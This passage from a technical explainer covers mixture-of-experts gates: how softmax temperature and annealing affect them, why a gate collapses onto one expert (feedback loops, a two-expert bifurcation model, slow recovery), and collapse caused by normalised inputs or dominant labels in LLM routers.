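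Because of the same equivalence, a gate's temperature can't be inferred from its behaviour unless something fixes the scale of the logits. T = 1 and T = 2 with doubled logits give identical predictions. *Is Temperature Sample Efficient for Softmax Gaussian Mixture of Experts?* (Nguyen, Akbarian and Ho, 2024) proves that estimates of the temperature and the gate's parameters improve more slowly than any power of the sample size n, perhaps as slowly as 1/ln n, while the predicted distribution improves at the ordinary rate of about 1/√n. At those rates, going from a thousand examples to a million would halve the first error and cut the second by a factor of about 32. The slow rate does no harm if only good predictions are needed. The paper's remedy is to pass the linear scores through a suitable nonlinear function before the softmax, so that scaling V no longer simply scales the logits. This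 restores the ordinary rate when the number of experts is known.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, measured an effective temperature in OLMoE, an open language model with 64 experts in each mixture layer. This is the temperature at which a softmax of the experts' average logits best reproduces the share of weight they receive. Over 14 training checkpoints it fell from 0.95 to 0.90, then rose to 1.08 in the released model, although the router's formula never changed. The measurement used only 50 short texts. Mouzouni also shows that, near an even load, a penalty for crowding an expert has almost the same effect as a higher temperature, so the loads alone can't separate the two. An earlier version of the paper reported that the crowding penalty rose sharply and then fell during training. Mouzouni withdrew that finding because the method divided the logits by their average absolute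 size, which changes when all the logits shift by the same amount, even though the routing doesn't.

### Changing it in training or afterwards

Changing the temperature after training only re-weights the experts. On the foggy road, with logits of 2 for the camera and 0 for the LiDAR, the combined probability of a car ahead is 0.89 at T = 0.5, 0.82 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 5. Above about T = 7 it falls below the braking threshold of 0.6. The temperature is a single number, so a modest set of held-out drives is enough to tune it. But if the LiDAR expert received too little training signal to learn anything, a higher temperature only gives more weight to its bad prediction.

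Changing the temperature during training changes what the experts learn, and the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Dynamic Convolution*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019) replaced each convolution kernel, a small filter that slides across the image, with four kernels that a softmax gate mixed for each image. Convolution is linear, so mixing the kernels gives the same result as mixing their outputs, and the kernels can stand in for experts. The ordinary network with single kernels scored 65.4% on ImageNet. The four-kernel network scored 64.8% at T = 1 and 69.4% at T = 30. They attribute the lower score at T = 1 to gate weights that were nearly all-or-nothing from early in training, so only a few kernels got any training.

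They then replaced the trained network's mixing weights in two ways. Averaging the kernels equally, the limit of infinite temperature, gave 36.0% accuracy. Using only the top kernel, the limit of zero temperature, gave 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The kernels had learned to work as a blend. The drop in accuracy is probably larger here than it would be for experts with finished predictions, because the replacement happened in many layers at once and the errors compound. In the pedestrian detector of Mees and colleagues, hard switching lowered average precision by only about nine points.

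In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, Li (2025) took a trained language model with 3 billion parameters and, in one layer at a time, replaced the fixed choice of top experts with a random draw from the softmax weights. At T = 0.3, this lowered calibration error in most middle and later layers and left accuracy largely unchanged, but it significantly reduced accuracy in the first two layers. Sampling in several layers at once improved calibration but notably reduced accuracy. The experiment changed both the selection rule and the temperature, so the benefit may come from the randomness rather than the specific temperature.

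### Annealing from high to low

Annealing means starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, so that every expert learns something before the gate settles on its choices. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) calls this standard practice for Gumbel-Softmax routing, which adds random noise to the logits so that a softmax imitates a random choice of one expert. The paper's final temperature is small but above zero, since at zero the choice has no usable gradient.

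In the image classifier, lowering T from 30 to 1 over the first 10 epochs of training raised accuracy to 69.9%, from 69.4% at a constant 30. Keeping T at 1 throughout gave an accuracy 5.1 points lower than lowering it from 30, even though both networks trained at T = 1 for the remaining 290 epochs. What the kernels learned in the first 10 epochs evidently affected the rest of training.

Whether annealing beats a well-chosen constant temperature is less clear. *Dynamic Convolutional Neural Networks as Efficient Pre-trained Audio Models* (2023) compared the same type of schedule, lowering the temperature from 30 to 1 over 30 epochs, with constant temperatures of 1, 10 and 30. A constant 10 did as well as the schedule, and the other two did slightly worse. The main benefit of annealing may be that engineers don't have to search for a good constant.

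In *EvoMoE*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2021) lowered the gate temperature in language models from 2.0 to 0.3 over 5,000 steps, dropping any expert whose weight fell below 0.001, and then ran only the top expert. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the third expert's weight would fall from 0.19 to 0.0012 on this schedule, so it would narrowly avoid being dropped before the switch to one expert. On English-to-German translation, the full method scored 29.6 BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, against 28.7 without the annealed gate stage. That stage also included Gumbel noise and a variable number of experts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature.

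### Learning the temperature

A gate can also learn its temperature, either as one number or as a separate number for each input. Per-input temperature is attractive because an ambiguous input ought to get more even weights than an easy one. Li added a small network that predicts a temperature T(x) for each token, and sampled the experts according to the resulting weights.

Training tends to drive such a temperature towards zero for the same reason that it enlarges the logits, which is that committing to the better expert lowers the loss on the training data. Li therefore added a penalty, −β times the average of ln T(x) over the batch, where β sets its strength. The penalty goes to infinity as T goes to zero. Its gradient with respect to T is −β/T for each input, before averaging, so it pushes T upward ten times as strongly at T = 0.1 as at T = 1. The penalty also keeps decreasing without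 limit as T rises, so β has to balance it against the task loss.

Li found that the temperature often collapsed despite this balance. As a test, Li fine-tuned the model on elementary science questions and checked whether the predicted temperature was higher on unfamiliar medical ones. The temperature's AUROC, the probability that a random medical question gets a higher temperature than a random science question, was 0.512, where 0.5 is random guessing. With the same router, the spread of the model's final answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.812. A low temperature from this network is therefore not evidence that the gate's confidence is justified.

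*Learning Multi-Modal Trajectory Policies for Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines a single learned temperature with routing noise in a robot controller. Its cosine gate divides the scores by the learned temperature T and then, in training only, adds Gaussian noise. Learning T removes the limit on how sharp a cosine gate's weights can be, since the gate can sharpen them by lowering T. Because the noise is added after the division, it matters less as T falls. Halving T doubles a typical gap between scores but leaves the noise the same size.

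Adding both the temperature and the noise made the use of experts more even and raised the average success rate from 53.25% to 54%. I wouldn't put much weight on that gain. Success rose on only one of the four groups of tasks, from 61.5% to 68.5%, and fell slightly on the other three. The same controller with no experts scored higher, at 54.92%. The temperature and the noise were only tested together, so their separate effects are unknown.

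### Which settings have evidence behind them

*Monkey Jump* is the nearest thing to a direct sweep of a routing temperature.

*Monkey Jump* (2026), a method for fine-tuning one model on many tasks, tested temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Results were best at 1.0 and comparable from 0.5 to 1.5. At 0.1 nearly all the weight went to one expert, and at 2.0 the weights were too even for the experts to specialise.

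This doesn't necessarily conflict with the image classifier, which did badly at T = 1 and well at T = 30, because the two temperatures aren't on a common scale. Logit gaps of 30 at T = 30 give the same weights as gaps of 1 at T = 1, so a published temperature is of little use without the size of the logits it divided. Routing entropy is easier to compare between gates because it depends only on the weights.

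The evidence is thinnest for gates that weight the finished predictions of a few experts once per input. The sweeps above come from kernels inside image and audio networks and from fine-tuned models with many tasks, and the robot controller routes pieces of tokens. None of these studies varied the temperature of a gate over a camera expert and a LiDAR expert. If the experts are frozen, a reasonable default for such a gate is to train at T = 1 and then tune T on held-out data. If the experts train jointly with the gate, the image results favour starting at a higher temperature, but how much higher depends on the logits.

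## Why does a gate collapse onto one expert?

A gate can collapse because the gate and the experts affect each other's training. An expert's accuracy changes the gate's logits, and the gate weight scales the gradient that the expert learns from. A small early lead can therefore grow even if no expert is better suited to the task.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a camera expert and a LiDAR expert start with equal weights, and the LiDAR expert happens to be slightly more accurate. The gate raises its logit a little, so its weight rises above 0.5 and it learns more from each example than the camera expert does. Its error then falls faster than the camera expert's, and the gate raises its logit again.

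The effect on learning grows quickly with the logit gap. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.2 makes the LiDAR expert learn from each example 1.2 times as strongly as the camera expert. A gap of 1 raises the factor to 2.7, and a gap of 3 raises it to 20.

The loop weakens if both experts can learn every training case, because the gradients on the logits shrink towards zero as the error does. The gate may then stop changing while it still uses both experts. If some error remains, because the experts are small or the task is hard, the gate keeps moving towards whichever expert is performing better.

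Shazeer and colleagues observed that their gate tended to settle on large weights for the same few experts, and they attributed this to the loop. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) called the same failure "module collapse" in networks that choose which of their modules to run. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) illustrated it with points scattered around two different straight lines. Three experts, each able to draw one line, start at random. The expert that starts closest to the data gets nearly all the points and learns a compromise line that fits neither group. The other two start with such large errors that the router tries them only when it explores at random, so they rarely get the training that would make them useful.

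In one set of image-classification experiments, most training methods that directly adjust the router's probabilities collapsed when the router had to decide from the input alone. Two methods that estimate the value of each choice kept using a variety of experts, but still finished about 30% below networks whose routers received task labels.

Hard routing strengthens the feedback between selection and training because an expert outside the top few gets no gradient. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows how this works inside a language model. Let x be the token's internal features. When the gate sends the token to an expert, training changes both the gate's vector for that expert and the expert's own input weights along the direction of x. If adding x lowers the loss, the expert later scores higher on similar tokens, so its lead on one kind of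 input spreads to similar inputs. If giving the expert more weight would have raised the loss, the change can instead subtract x, so selection does not always reinforce itself.

Varre and colleagues study the simplified softmax system from the previous section, where a softmax mixes trainable vectors to match one target. They prove that, when training starts from equal weights with the logistic loss, the vector that starts closest to the target direction stays ahead throughout training. The gaps between the vectors also grow. Initialisation therefore determines which vector wins, although any of them could have learned the target.

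### A model with two experts

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to one equation. Each of two experts has a score rᵢ, which acts as its logit, and a softmax at temperature T turns the scores into probabilities p₁ and p₂. At each step the router picks one expert at random with these probabilities and raises its score by an amount proportional to a, the strength of reinforcement. Both scores also shrink towards zero at a rate γ, much as weight decay would shrink them, and a constant drift bᵢ may favour one expert. When the steps are small, the randomness averages out:

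drᵢ/dt = a·pᵢ − γ·rᵢ + bᵢ

Let y = r₁ − r₂ be the gap between the scores and h = b₁ − b₂ the bias towards the first expert. For two experts, p₁ − p₂ equals tanh(y/2T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γ·y + h

The first term is the loop, which widens any lead, and the second is the decay, which shrinks it. Without a bias, the even split y = 0 is always a resting point. To find out whether it is stable, take a very small lead. Then tanh(y/2T) is close to y/2T, and

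dy/dt ≈ (a/2T − γ)·y

The lead grows if a > 2γT. If a ≤ 2γT, leads of every size shrink, because tanh(u) < u for any positive u, so the decay always exceeds the reinforcement. An even split is therefore unstable below the critical temperature T = a/(2γ).

Above the threshold, the gap y settles where a·tanh(y/2T) = γ·y, because tanh can't exceed 1 while the decay keeps rising with y. With a = 3 and γ = T = 1, the threshold is a = 2 and the gap settles at 2.58, so one expert gets 93% of the load and the other 7%. Either expert can take the lead. The imbalance grows quickly just past the threshold. At a = 2.2, 10% above it, the split is already about 75 to 25.

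If T rises to 2, the threshold rises to 4, above a = 3, so the even split is stable again. This effect lasts because, without a bias, the decay limits the score gap to a/γ, so the scores can't grow enough to offset the higher temperature.

### Why a small correction does not undo the collapse

Suppose the first expert holds 93% of the load at a = 3 and γ = T = 1, and an engineer adds a bias h in favour of the second. Without the bias, the net push that maintains the lead y is 3·tanh(y/2) − y, which peaks at 0.415 when y = 1.32. As the bias increases towards 0.415, the resting point moves and the first expert's share falls gradually from 93% towards 79%. Above 0.415, no resting point remains on that side, and the share drops to about 4%.

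Removing the bias does not restore the old state. The first expert's share rises only to 7%, and it takes a bias of more than 0.415 in its favour to flip the gate back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At T = 2, by contrast, a bias of 0.4 produces a split of 67 to 33, which disappears along with the bias. For any a above the threshold, the bias needed for a flip is

H = 2γT·(sinh q · cosh q − q), where cosh² q = a/(2γT)

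Kiselev checked the equation against simulations of the original random rule on batches of tokens. The load switched one way at one bias and back at another, and the width of this loop grew with *a* roughly as the formula predicts. Imbalance appeared only at temperatures somewhat below *a*/2γ, because a lead near the threshold grows too slowly to show up in a finite run.

For N experts, the even split becomes unstable at a = NγT. Adding experts raises this threshold, but the threshold only covers small disturbances. For four experts with a = 3.5 and γ = T = 1, which is below the threshold of 4, the same equations show that the even split is stable, but so is a state in which a single expert has about 84% of the load. If one expert's share rises above about 39% while the others stay equal, the gate moves to that second state. A gate can therefore look stable for a long time and still collapse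 after a large enough shock, such as a run of unusual data.

### Collapse in small trained gates

In the equation, an expert's score rises whenever the router picks it, whether or not its prediction was right. Kiselev therefore also trained small mixtures in which the gate and the experts learn from data. In the first task, x ranged from −1 to 1, and the target followed one line for negative x and another for positive x. Two linear experts can fit both lines, but one alone fits them badly. The gate took a weighted average of the experts' outputs, and Kiselev slowly changed a bias added to its logit. With a small bias, the gate learned to switch experts near x = 0. With a large bias, it used one expert everywhere and the error rose.

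The second experiment used hard routing to one expert. Without a balancing penalty, a modest bias sent almost all of the load to one expert. The penalty adds λ times the squared distance of each expert's average weight from one half. With λ = 1, the load shifted more gradually and complete collapse came later.

Kiselev then held the bias at 2 and trained from scratch with different values of λ. Small penalties barely changed the result, but past a certain strength the imbalance and the error both fell substantially. The two-expert equation may explain why weak penalties did so little. Adding feedback of strength ρ against uneven load replaces a with a − ρ. At a = 3 and γ = T = 1, a strength of 0.5 changes the split only from 93 to 7 to about 86 to 14, and the even split becomes stable only when ρ reaches 1. The comparison is loose because hard routing switches abruptly between experts, while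 the equation is smooth.

The third experiment classified small images of handwritten digits with two experts that each passed the image through only four internal units. Averaged over five initialisations, a stronger bias increased the imbalance and lowered test accuracy, and a penalty with λ = 1 largely prevented both. When Kiselev fixed the bias and increased λ, accuracy recovered overall, though not at every step. With wider experts, collapse hardly affected accuracy because one expert could solve the whole task.

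These experiments support the claims that collapse hurts when the experts need to share the work and that countering uneven load can help. They are weaker evidence that a gate collapses through its own feedback, because Kiselev imposed the bias from outside.

### Why a small weight recovers slowly

Suppose a gate has collapsed onto the LiDAR and the camera has a weight of x. Conditions change and the camera becomes the better expert. Xu and colleagues calculate how long its weight takes to recover. Let Δ be the camera's advantage, the amount by which the loss falls faster when a little weight moves to the camera instead of the LiDAR. Gradient descent on the logits changes the gap between them at the rate

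2x(1 − x)·Δ

and a change in the gap moves the weight by a further factor of x(1 − x), so

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²·Δ

The factor x(1 − x) is the softmax Jacobian, which measures how much the weights respond to the logits. Its square produces the double slowdown described in the previous section. Integrating the equation gives a time of about 1/(2xΔ) to reach a fixed weight when the starting weight x is small.

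Some other training rules remove one or both factors. Entropic mirror descent, which multiplies the weights directly, has one factor, and gradient descent on the weights themselves, kept to a sum of one, has none. For a constant advantage of Δ = 1, the times needed to reach a weight of 0.5 are:

| Starting weight | Both factors (ordinary softmax gate) | One factor | No factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
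| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

Assuming a constant advantage is reasonable for the blended and separate-error losses, but less so for the mixture loss. Under the mixture loss, if the dominant expert is very wrong, a good suppressed expert's advantage grows roughly as 1/x, which cancels one of the two factors of x. Recovery from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes about 2.8 time units instead of 54. This speedup disappears if the suppressed expert is also wrong, as an expert that has received little training often will be.

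With three or more experts, a suppressed expert's weight can rise for reasons unrelated to its merit, so a growing weight is weak evidence that the expert has become useful. When the leading expert is losing weight to the second, its logit falls quickly because its weight is large, and the softmax spreads some of the freed weight over all the experts, including a third with almost none. Xu and colleagues express this effect as a covariance between the other experts' weights and their loss gradients. If the covariance stays positive, the suppressed expert recovers in a time proportional to ln(1/x), where x is its starting weight. Without the covariance, the expert has to rely on its own advantage, and the time is proportional to 1/x.

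The same slow recovery appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which action to choose. Training a softmax over actions by gradient ascent on the average reward is mathematically the same as training a gate over frozen experts on the separate-error loss, with each reward equal to minus the expert's error. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward starts at 0.149, well below the rewards of both good actions. But the logit of the second-best action initially rises 4.4 times as fast as that of the best, because the second-best starts with five times the probability. The program moves to the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

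*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports the same trap when the best action starts with probability 0.01 and the second-best with 0.05. When these probabilities are swapped, the program is close to the best choice after 100 steps. So a gate can stay on the wrong expert for a long time even when no expert is learning, and a small difference in initial weights can determine whether it does.

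### Long-lasting but not always permanent

A softmax never gives an expert a weight of exactly zero, so in soft routing a suppressed expert always receives some gradient. Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result for a gate and experts that train together on the blended squared loss, with one target and each expert a vector that can take any value. For any positive expert learning rate, every weight converges to a value above zero. The experts eventually remove the error, and the logits then stop moving.

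The theorem guarantees each expert a positive weight, but the weights can still end up very unbalanced. The proof bounds how far the logits can move, and the bound loosens as the experts learn more slowly. If two experts start at 0.5 and each logit can move by at most 5, the guaranteed minimum weight is about 0.00005. When the experts learn much more slowly than the gate, the gate behaves for a long time as if they were frozen and can concentrate almost completely on one of them. It may then stay there, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights recover.

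To test whether a suppressed expert recovers in a working network, Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer language model on news articles without load balancing. Each layer had eight experts, with two active for each token. After about 30,000 steps, they suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps, then released it in one copy of the model and kept it suppressed in another. Over eight random seeds, 24 of the 32 released experts regained an average weight of at least 0.05, at two consecutive checks, within another 1,024 steps. None of the experts that stayed suppressed did. With a cap on how many tokens each expert could process, 29 of 32 recovered.

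A second test asked what drives the recovery. They set the suppressed expert's average weight to one of four starting values and trained two copies on the same data. One copy trained normally. In the other, they replaced the gradients on the gate's parameters for the suppressed expert and for its strongest rival with the average of the two, but only the part that came from one class of news article. Those articles could then no longer train the gate to prefer one of these experts over the other. The shares that recovered within 1,024 steps, over 16 seeds and without the cap, were:

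| Starting weight | Normal training | With the gradient difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.02 | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 0.04 | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Averaged over all starting weights, recovery took 796 steps with normal training, counting runs that never recovered as 1,024 steps. Removing the difference delayed recovery by 44 steps (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). With the cap, the delay was 59 steps (40 to 81). The gradients from that class of article clearly helped, but a delay of about 6% suggests that most of the recovery came from other sources.

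Lower starting weights recovered much less often, as the theory predicts, although they also had further to go to reach 0.05. The experiment does not test the 1/x law. The model used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose rescaled steps probably remove much of the first slowdown. The suppressed experts had also trained for about 30,000 steps and were held back for only 1,024, so they were competent when they returned. An expert suppressed from the start would be less competent.

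Hard routing can make collapse nearly permanent, since an expert that never runs gets no training signal from the task. Kiselev found such dead regions in the hard-routed experiments and notes that the smooth equation does not describe them. In real networks, collapse is sometimes reversible. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies image-generating models, some layers that had nearly stopped using their experts became active again during training warm-up. Others, including the first layer, were still deadlocked at step 3,000 of 5,000.

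### Telling collapse from justified concentration

The same theory describes when a gate should concentrate its weight on one expert. Xu and colleagues consider frozen experts and the blended squared loss. The gate can produce any weighted average of the experts' outputs, and the best one is the closest to the target. Suppose two experts output 0.9 and 0.2. If the target is 1, the closest achievable output is 0.9, so the best weights are 1 and 0. If the target is 0.6, the best weights are 0.57 and 0.43, and a gate that gives the first expert nearly all the weight has collapsed.

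With more experts, the best weighted average may need only some of them. Xu and colleagues place three experts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a target at (0.35, −0.20). The closest achievable output is (0.35, 0), which needs weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. They prove that the weights of unneeded experts shrink to zero once the loss is lower than at every suboptimal resting point. In simulations from 600 random starts, the gate had discarded the third expert in 578 runs by the end and had not yet done so in the other 22. A gate that starts with a weight of exactly zero on an expert it needs can never recover that expert.

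To test whether a gate's concentration on one expert is justified for a particular kind of input, we can move a little weight from that expert to a neglected one and measure the loss on held-out examples of that kind. If the loss falls, the gate is neglecting a useful expert. If it rises, the concentration is justified for the experts as they are now.

The test needs to be run separately on each kind of input. In the driving recordings described at the start, the camera alone did better in dense fog than the two detectors that merged the sensors without adjustment, but slightly worse in clear weather. A gate that gave the camera nearly all the weight in every frame might be justified in fog but lose a point or two in clear weather.

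*Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a gate that serves two families of statistical estimation tasks, each with its own best expert. The best gate puts all the weight for each family on that family's expert. Training reaches this division with high probability under the paper's assumptions, but when the typical values to estimate vary widely, some initialisations may lead the gate to send everything to a single expert.

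The test will often miss a collapse, because an undertrained expert usually fails it. If the camera expert got almost no training, giving it more weight makes the predictions worse, so the concentration on the LiDAR looks justified. Whether the gate collapsed during training depends on how good the neglected expert would have been if it had learned properly. Finding out requires a second training run, for example one that trains the expert alone or keeps the load more even, and then a comparison of the two complete systems.

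Kirsch and colleagues found that collapsed networks gave the training data a lower likelihood than networks that kept their modules in use, so collapse in those networks was a failure of training. In the 1991 vowel experiments, concentration seems more justified, because the mixtures matched the accuracy of single networks even though most of their experts ended up unused.

### What the small models leave out

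Kiselev's equation has no inputs, so it can't describe a gate that uses the LiDAR on clear roads and the camera in fog. Xu and colleagues' proofs about convergence and lasting concentration use a single target. In a real gate, the same parameters set the weights for every input, so training on thousands of clear frames that favor the LiDAR can raise its logit in fog too. Xu and colleagues also show that a simple linear gate can begin to separate groups of inputs only if its features differ between them, so a gate can fail because its features don't distinguish the groups.

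The models also simplify the experts. Kiselev's two-expert equation contains no measure of accuracy. Xu and colleagues' joint-training theorem treats experts as free vectors that can reach any target, but a real camera expert can't detect a car that the camera never recorded. With such limits, some error always remains, and the gate's logits may keep moving for much longer than the theorem implies.

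None of the trained examples covers a gate over different sensors. Kiselev's line-fitting task is the closest, since its gate assigns weights to finished predictions once per input, but its two experts have identical designs. Sensor experts can differ in how fast they learn. Rosenbaum and colleagues point out that a router choosing between different kinds of modules would have to predict which will be better after more training, but can only measure how good they are now. If a camera expert needs ten times as many examples as the LiDAR expert, the gate could shift its weight to the LiDAR expert long before the camera expert became the better of the two.

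## Can a gate collapse because of its inputs or labels?

A gate can collapse because of either. Its input may lack the information needed to tell one kind of case from another, or one expert may be the correct label so often that always choosing it is the best available strategy. Better optimisation fixes neither problem, because the optimiser can only use the input and objective that engineers supply. The evidence on inputs comes mainly from forecasting models, and the evidence on labels comes from routers that send each query to one language model.

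### Inputs that lack the necessary information

*Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of measurements over time. To forecast a new series, engineers usually freeze the network and train a small output head on its internal features. The paper replaces that single head with five heads of different designs, which serve as the experts, and a softmax gate that weights them once for each window of 512 time steps.

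Many of these networks first normalise each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This helps with series whose level drifts, but it can also make very different windows identical. The readings 10, 11, 12 and the readings 100, 110, 120 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. A gate that uses features computed after this step gets the same input for both windows, so it can't send them to different heads, even if one head is better for quiet periods and another for large swings.

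The gate collapsed when Phan and colleagues trained the last two or four layers of MOMENT, a foundation model with this normalisation, along with the gate and heads. Routing entropy fell to 0.000 in 7 of 12 settings and averaged less than 0.55 in the other 5, where an even split would give 1.61. On hourly readings from an electricity transformer, with four layers training, entropy fell from 0.51 to zero in about 40 steps. Under the same conditions, the entropy for Timer-XL, a foundation model without this normalisation, stayed at about 1.60 for 400 steps.

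### What normalisation removes

The argument for why this happens uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. Let X be the window, M its mean, Σ its standard deviation and S the normalised shape. Let E be the expert that some routing rule picks after reading the whole window. Since X can be rebuilt from S, M and Σ, the chain rule for mutual information gives

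I(X; E) = I(S; E) + I(M, Σ; E | S)

The last term is the information that the mean and scale add about the right choice once the shape is known. A gate that receives only S loses this information. Suppose half of all windows are quiet and half are volatile, both halves contain the same mix of shapes, and each half needs its own expert. The right choice then has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the shape provides no information about it.

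In real data, the shape often contains information about the mean and scale. The loss is then at least I(M, Σ; E) − I(M, Σ; S), but this bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. On exchange-rate data, Phan and colleagues estimated the two terms at 0.30 and 1.26, which makes the bound negative, yet routing on the raw input still reduced the error by 66.5%.

The mutual-information argument explains why the gate chooses badly, but not why it concentrates its weight on one expert. If its input is uninformative, the gate does best to give every window the same weights, which would be 0.5 and 0.5 in the example. Concentration also requires the feedback loop between the gate and the experts. When all windows look alike, a head that leads on some of them will lead on the rest too. Unfrozen layers strengthen the loop by adapting their features to the leading head.

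An experiment by Phan and colleagues supports this distinction. They gave normalised windows to a gate designed to read raw ones. The error rose by 60% to 88% while the routing entropy stayed high, so the gate was still spreading its weight but allocating it badly.

### Controls and failed rescues

The cleanest control changes only the gate's input. When the same softmax gate received the window before normalisation, the entropy was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all 12 settings, and the forecasting error fell by 41% to 88%. Phan and colleagues also switched off the normalisation inside MOMENT. On the transformer data, this raised the entropy from zero to 1.32 and cut the error from 1.154 to 0.575. That comparison is less clean because the heads regain the mean and scale along with the gate. The comparison with Timer-XL is weaker still because the two networks also differ in size and training.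 Image classifiers with a similar normalisation collapsed in the same way, so the effect is not limited to time series.

The standard remedies for collapse did little. Phan and colleagues tried 12 configurations from five families, including penalties on uneven load and on large logits, in 720 training runs. The best configuration reduced the error by 10.9%, but the error was still 2.7 times that of their own gate on the raw input. The strongest load-balancing penalty raised the error by 67.7%. Spreading the windows over more heads can't help much if the gate has no basis for choosing a head for each window.

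Their own design reads the raw window through a gate with only 853 parameters and runs two of the five heads. It beat the best single head in all 54 comparisons (18 settings with three random seeds each), with errors 26% to 79% lower, but it was not compared with another working gate. The heads read features that lack the mean and scale, so some of the gain may come from the gate weights passing some of that information to the forecast, rather than from choosing the right expert.

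A single linear layer, trained from scratch on each dataset, still did better than the gated system. Its error was 0.416 on the transformer data and 0.208 on the weather data, compared with 0.680 and 0.276 for the gated system. When Phan and colleagues also gave the raw window to the heads, the system matched or beat the linear layer on five of six datasets, so the experts evidently needed the missing information as much as the gate did.

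Another control is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Shuffling the time steps within a window left the routing unchanged, so the gate seems to rely on quantities that do not depend on order, such as the mean and scale. Yet appending the mean and scale to the normalised features left the error 42% to 239% higher than with the raw input, and 11 of 18 settings still collapsed. Perhaps a few added numbers have too little influence beside hundreds of features that are themselves changing. In that case, the collapse depends partly on how easily the gate can learn from its input, not only on what the input contains.

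Engineers can estimate before training whether a dataset is at risk. Phan and colleagues do this by dividing the variance of the windows' means and scales by the variance of their normalised shapes. Across nine datasets, a higher ratio went with a larger reduction in error from raw routing (rank correlation −0.88). The ratio was 2.17 for exchange rates and 0.14 for road traffic, where raw routing didn't help. Nine datasets is a small sample, and the solar power dataset was an outlier.

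A sensor gate can lose information in the same way. If preprocessing gives every camera image the same average brightness and contrast before the gate reads it, a dark road looks more like a sunlit one, and the gate loses a good clue that the camera is unreliable. To fix this, the gate can read the image, or a few statistics of it, before that step.

### Labels that favour one answer

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran 51,689 queries through four language models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters. A copy of the 26-billion-parameter model graded the answers. Each query's label was the cheapest model whose answer got full marks.

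Three routers were trained on 12,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where 79.3% of the labels named the smallest model. On held-out instructions, the routers picked the labelled model 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the time, while a rule that always names the smallest model scores 79.3%. Two of the routers identified none of the queries that needed a larger model. The third, a fine-tuned language model, found 3.6% of the queries labelled for the 26-billion-parameter model and none of those labelled for the other two.

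Garg and Sagtani then replaced the query features with random numbers and, separately, shuffled the labels. Both routers scored 79.30%, so the original features added essentially nothing to the choice.

Bayes' rule shows why a dominant label is hard to overcome. For the largest model, which had 4.2% of the labels, the odds are

P(largest | query) / P(smallest | query) = (4.2 / 79.3) × P(query | largest) / P(query | smallest)

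A router that minimises its classification errors picks the largest model only if the query's features are more than about 19 times as common among queries that need that model as among queries that the smallest one can handle. For the two models in between, the factors are about 8 and 12. Features such as query length rarely provide evidence that strong.

As a positive control, Garg and Sagtani trained a classifier that gave rare labels more weight. Its recall ranged from 9% to 55% across the four models, which they take as proof that the task is learnable. But the average recall was 31%, and random guessing would get 25%. The features seem to carry little information, and reweighting the labels can't add any. This router's collapse therefore has both causes, a weak input and a dominant label, and the random-feature and shuffled-label tests can't separate them.

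Always choosing the smallest model predicts these labels almost as well as possible, but it can be a poor way to answer queries. Sending an easy query to a large model wastes money, while sending a hard one to a small model risks a wrong answer. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of routing methods, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) point out that most routers combine both mistakes into a single score.

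The labels can also be wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the grading model gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% chose the correct letter. Moving from the smallest model to the largest gained 15.9 points under the grading model's scores and 28.9 under the answer key. One reason is that a length limit cut off 65% of the responses. These grading errors didn't cause the collapse described above, because the routers were trained only on Alpaca, but a router trained on such labels would learn to underuse the larger model.

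### Ties and the most expensive model

In language-model routing, the term "routing collapse" goes back to *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026), where it originally meant drifting towards the most expensive model. The paper used RouterBench, which records how 11 language models answered the same queries and what each answer cost. As the spending limit per query rose, existing routers sent nearly 100% of queries to GPT-4, the strongest model. An oracle, which knows every model's score in advance and breaks ties by price, sent GPT-4 fewer than 20%. The routers collapsed even on their own training queries, so a failure to generalise can't be the whole explanation.

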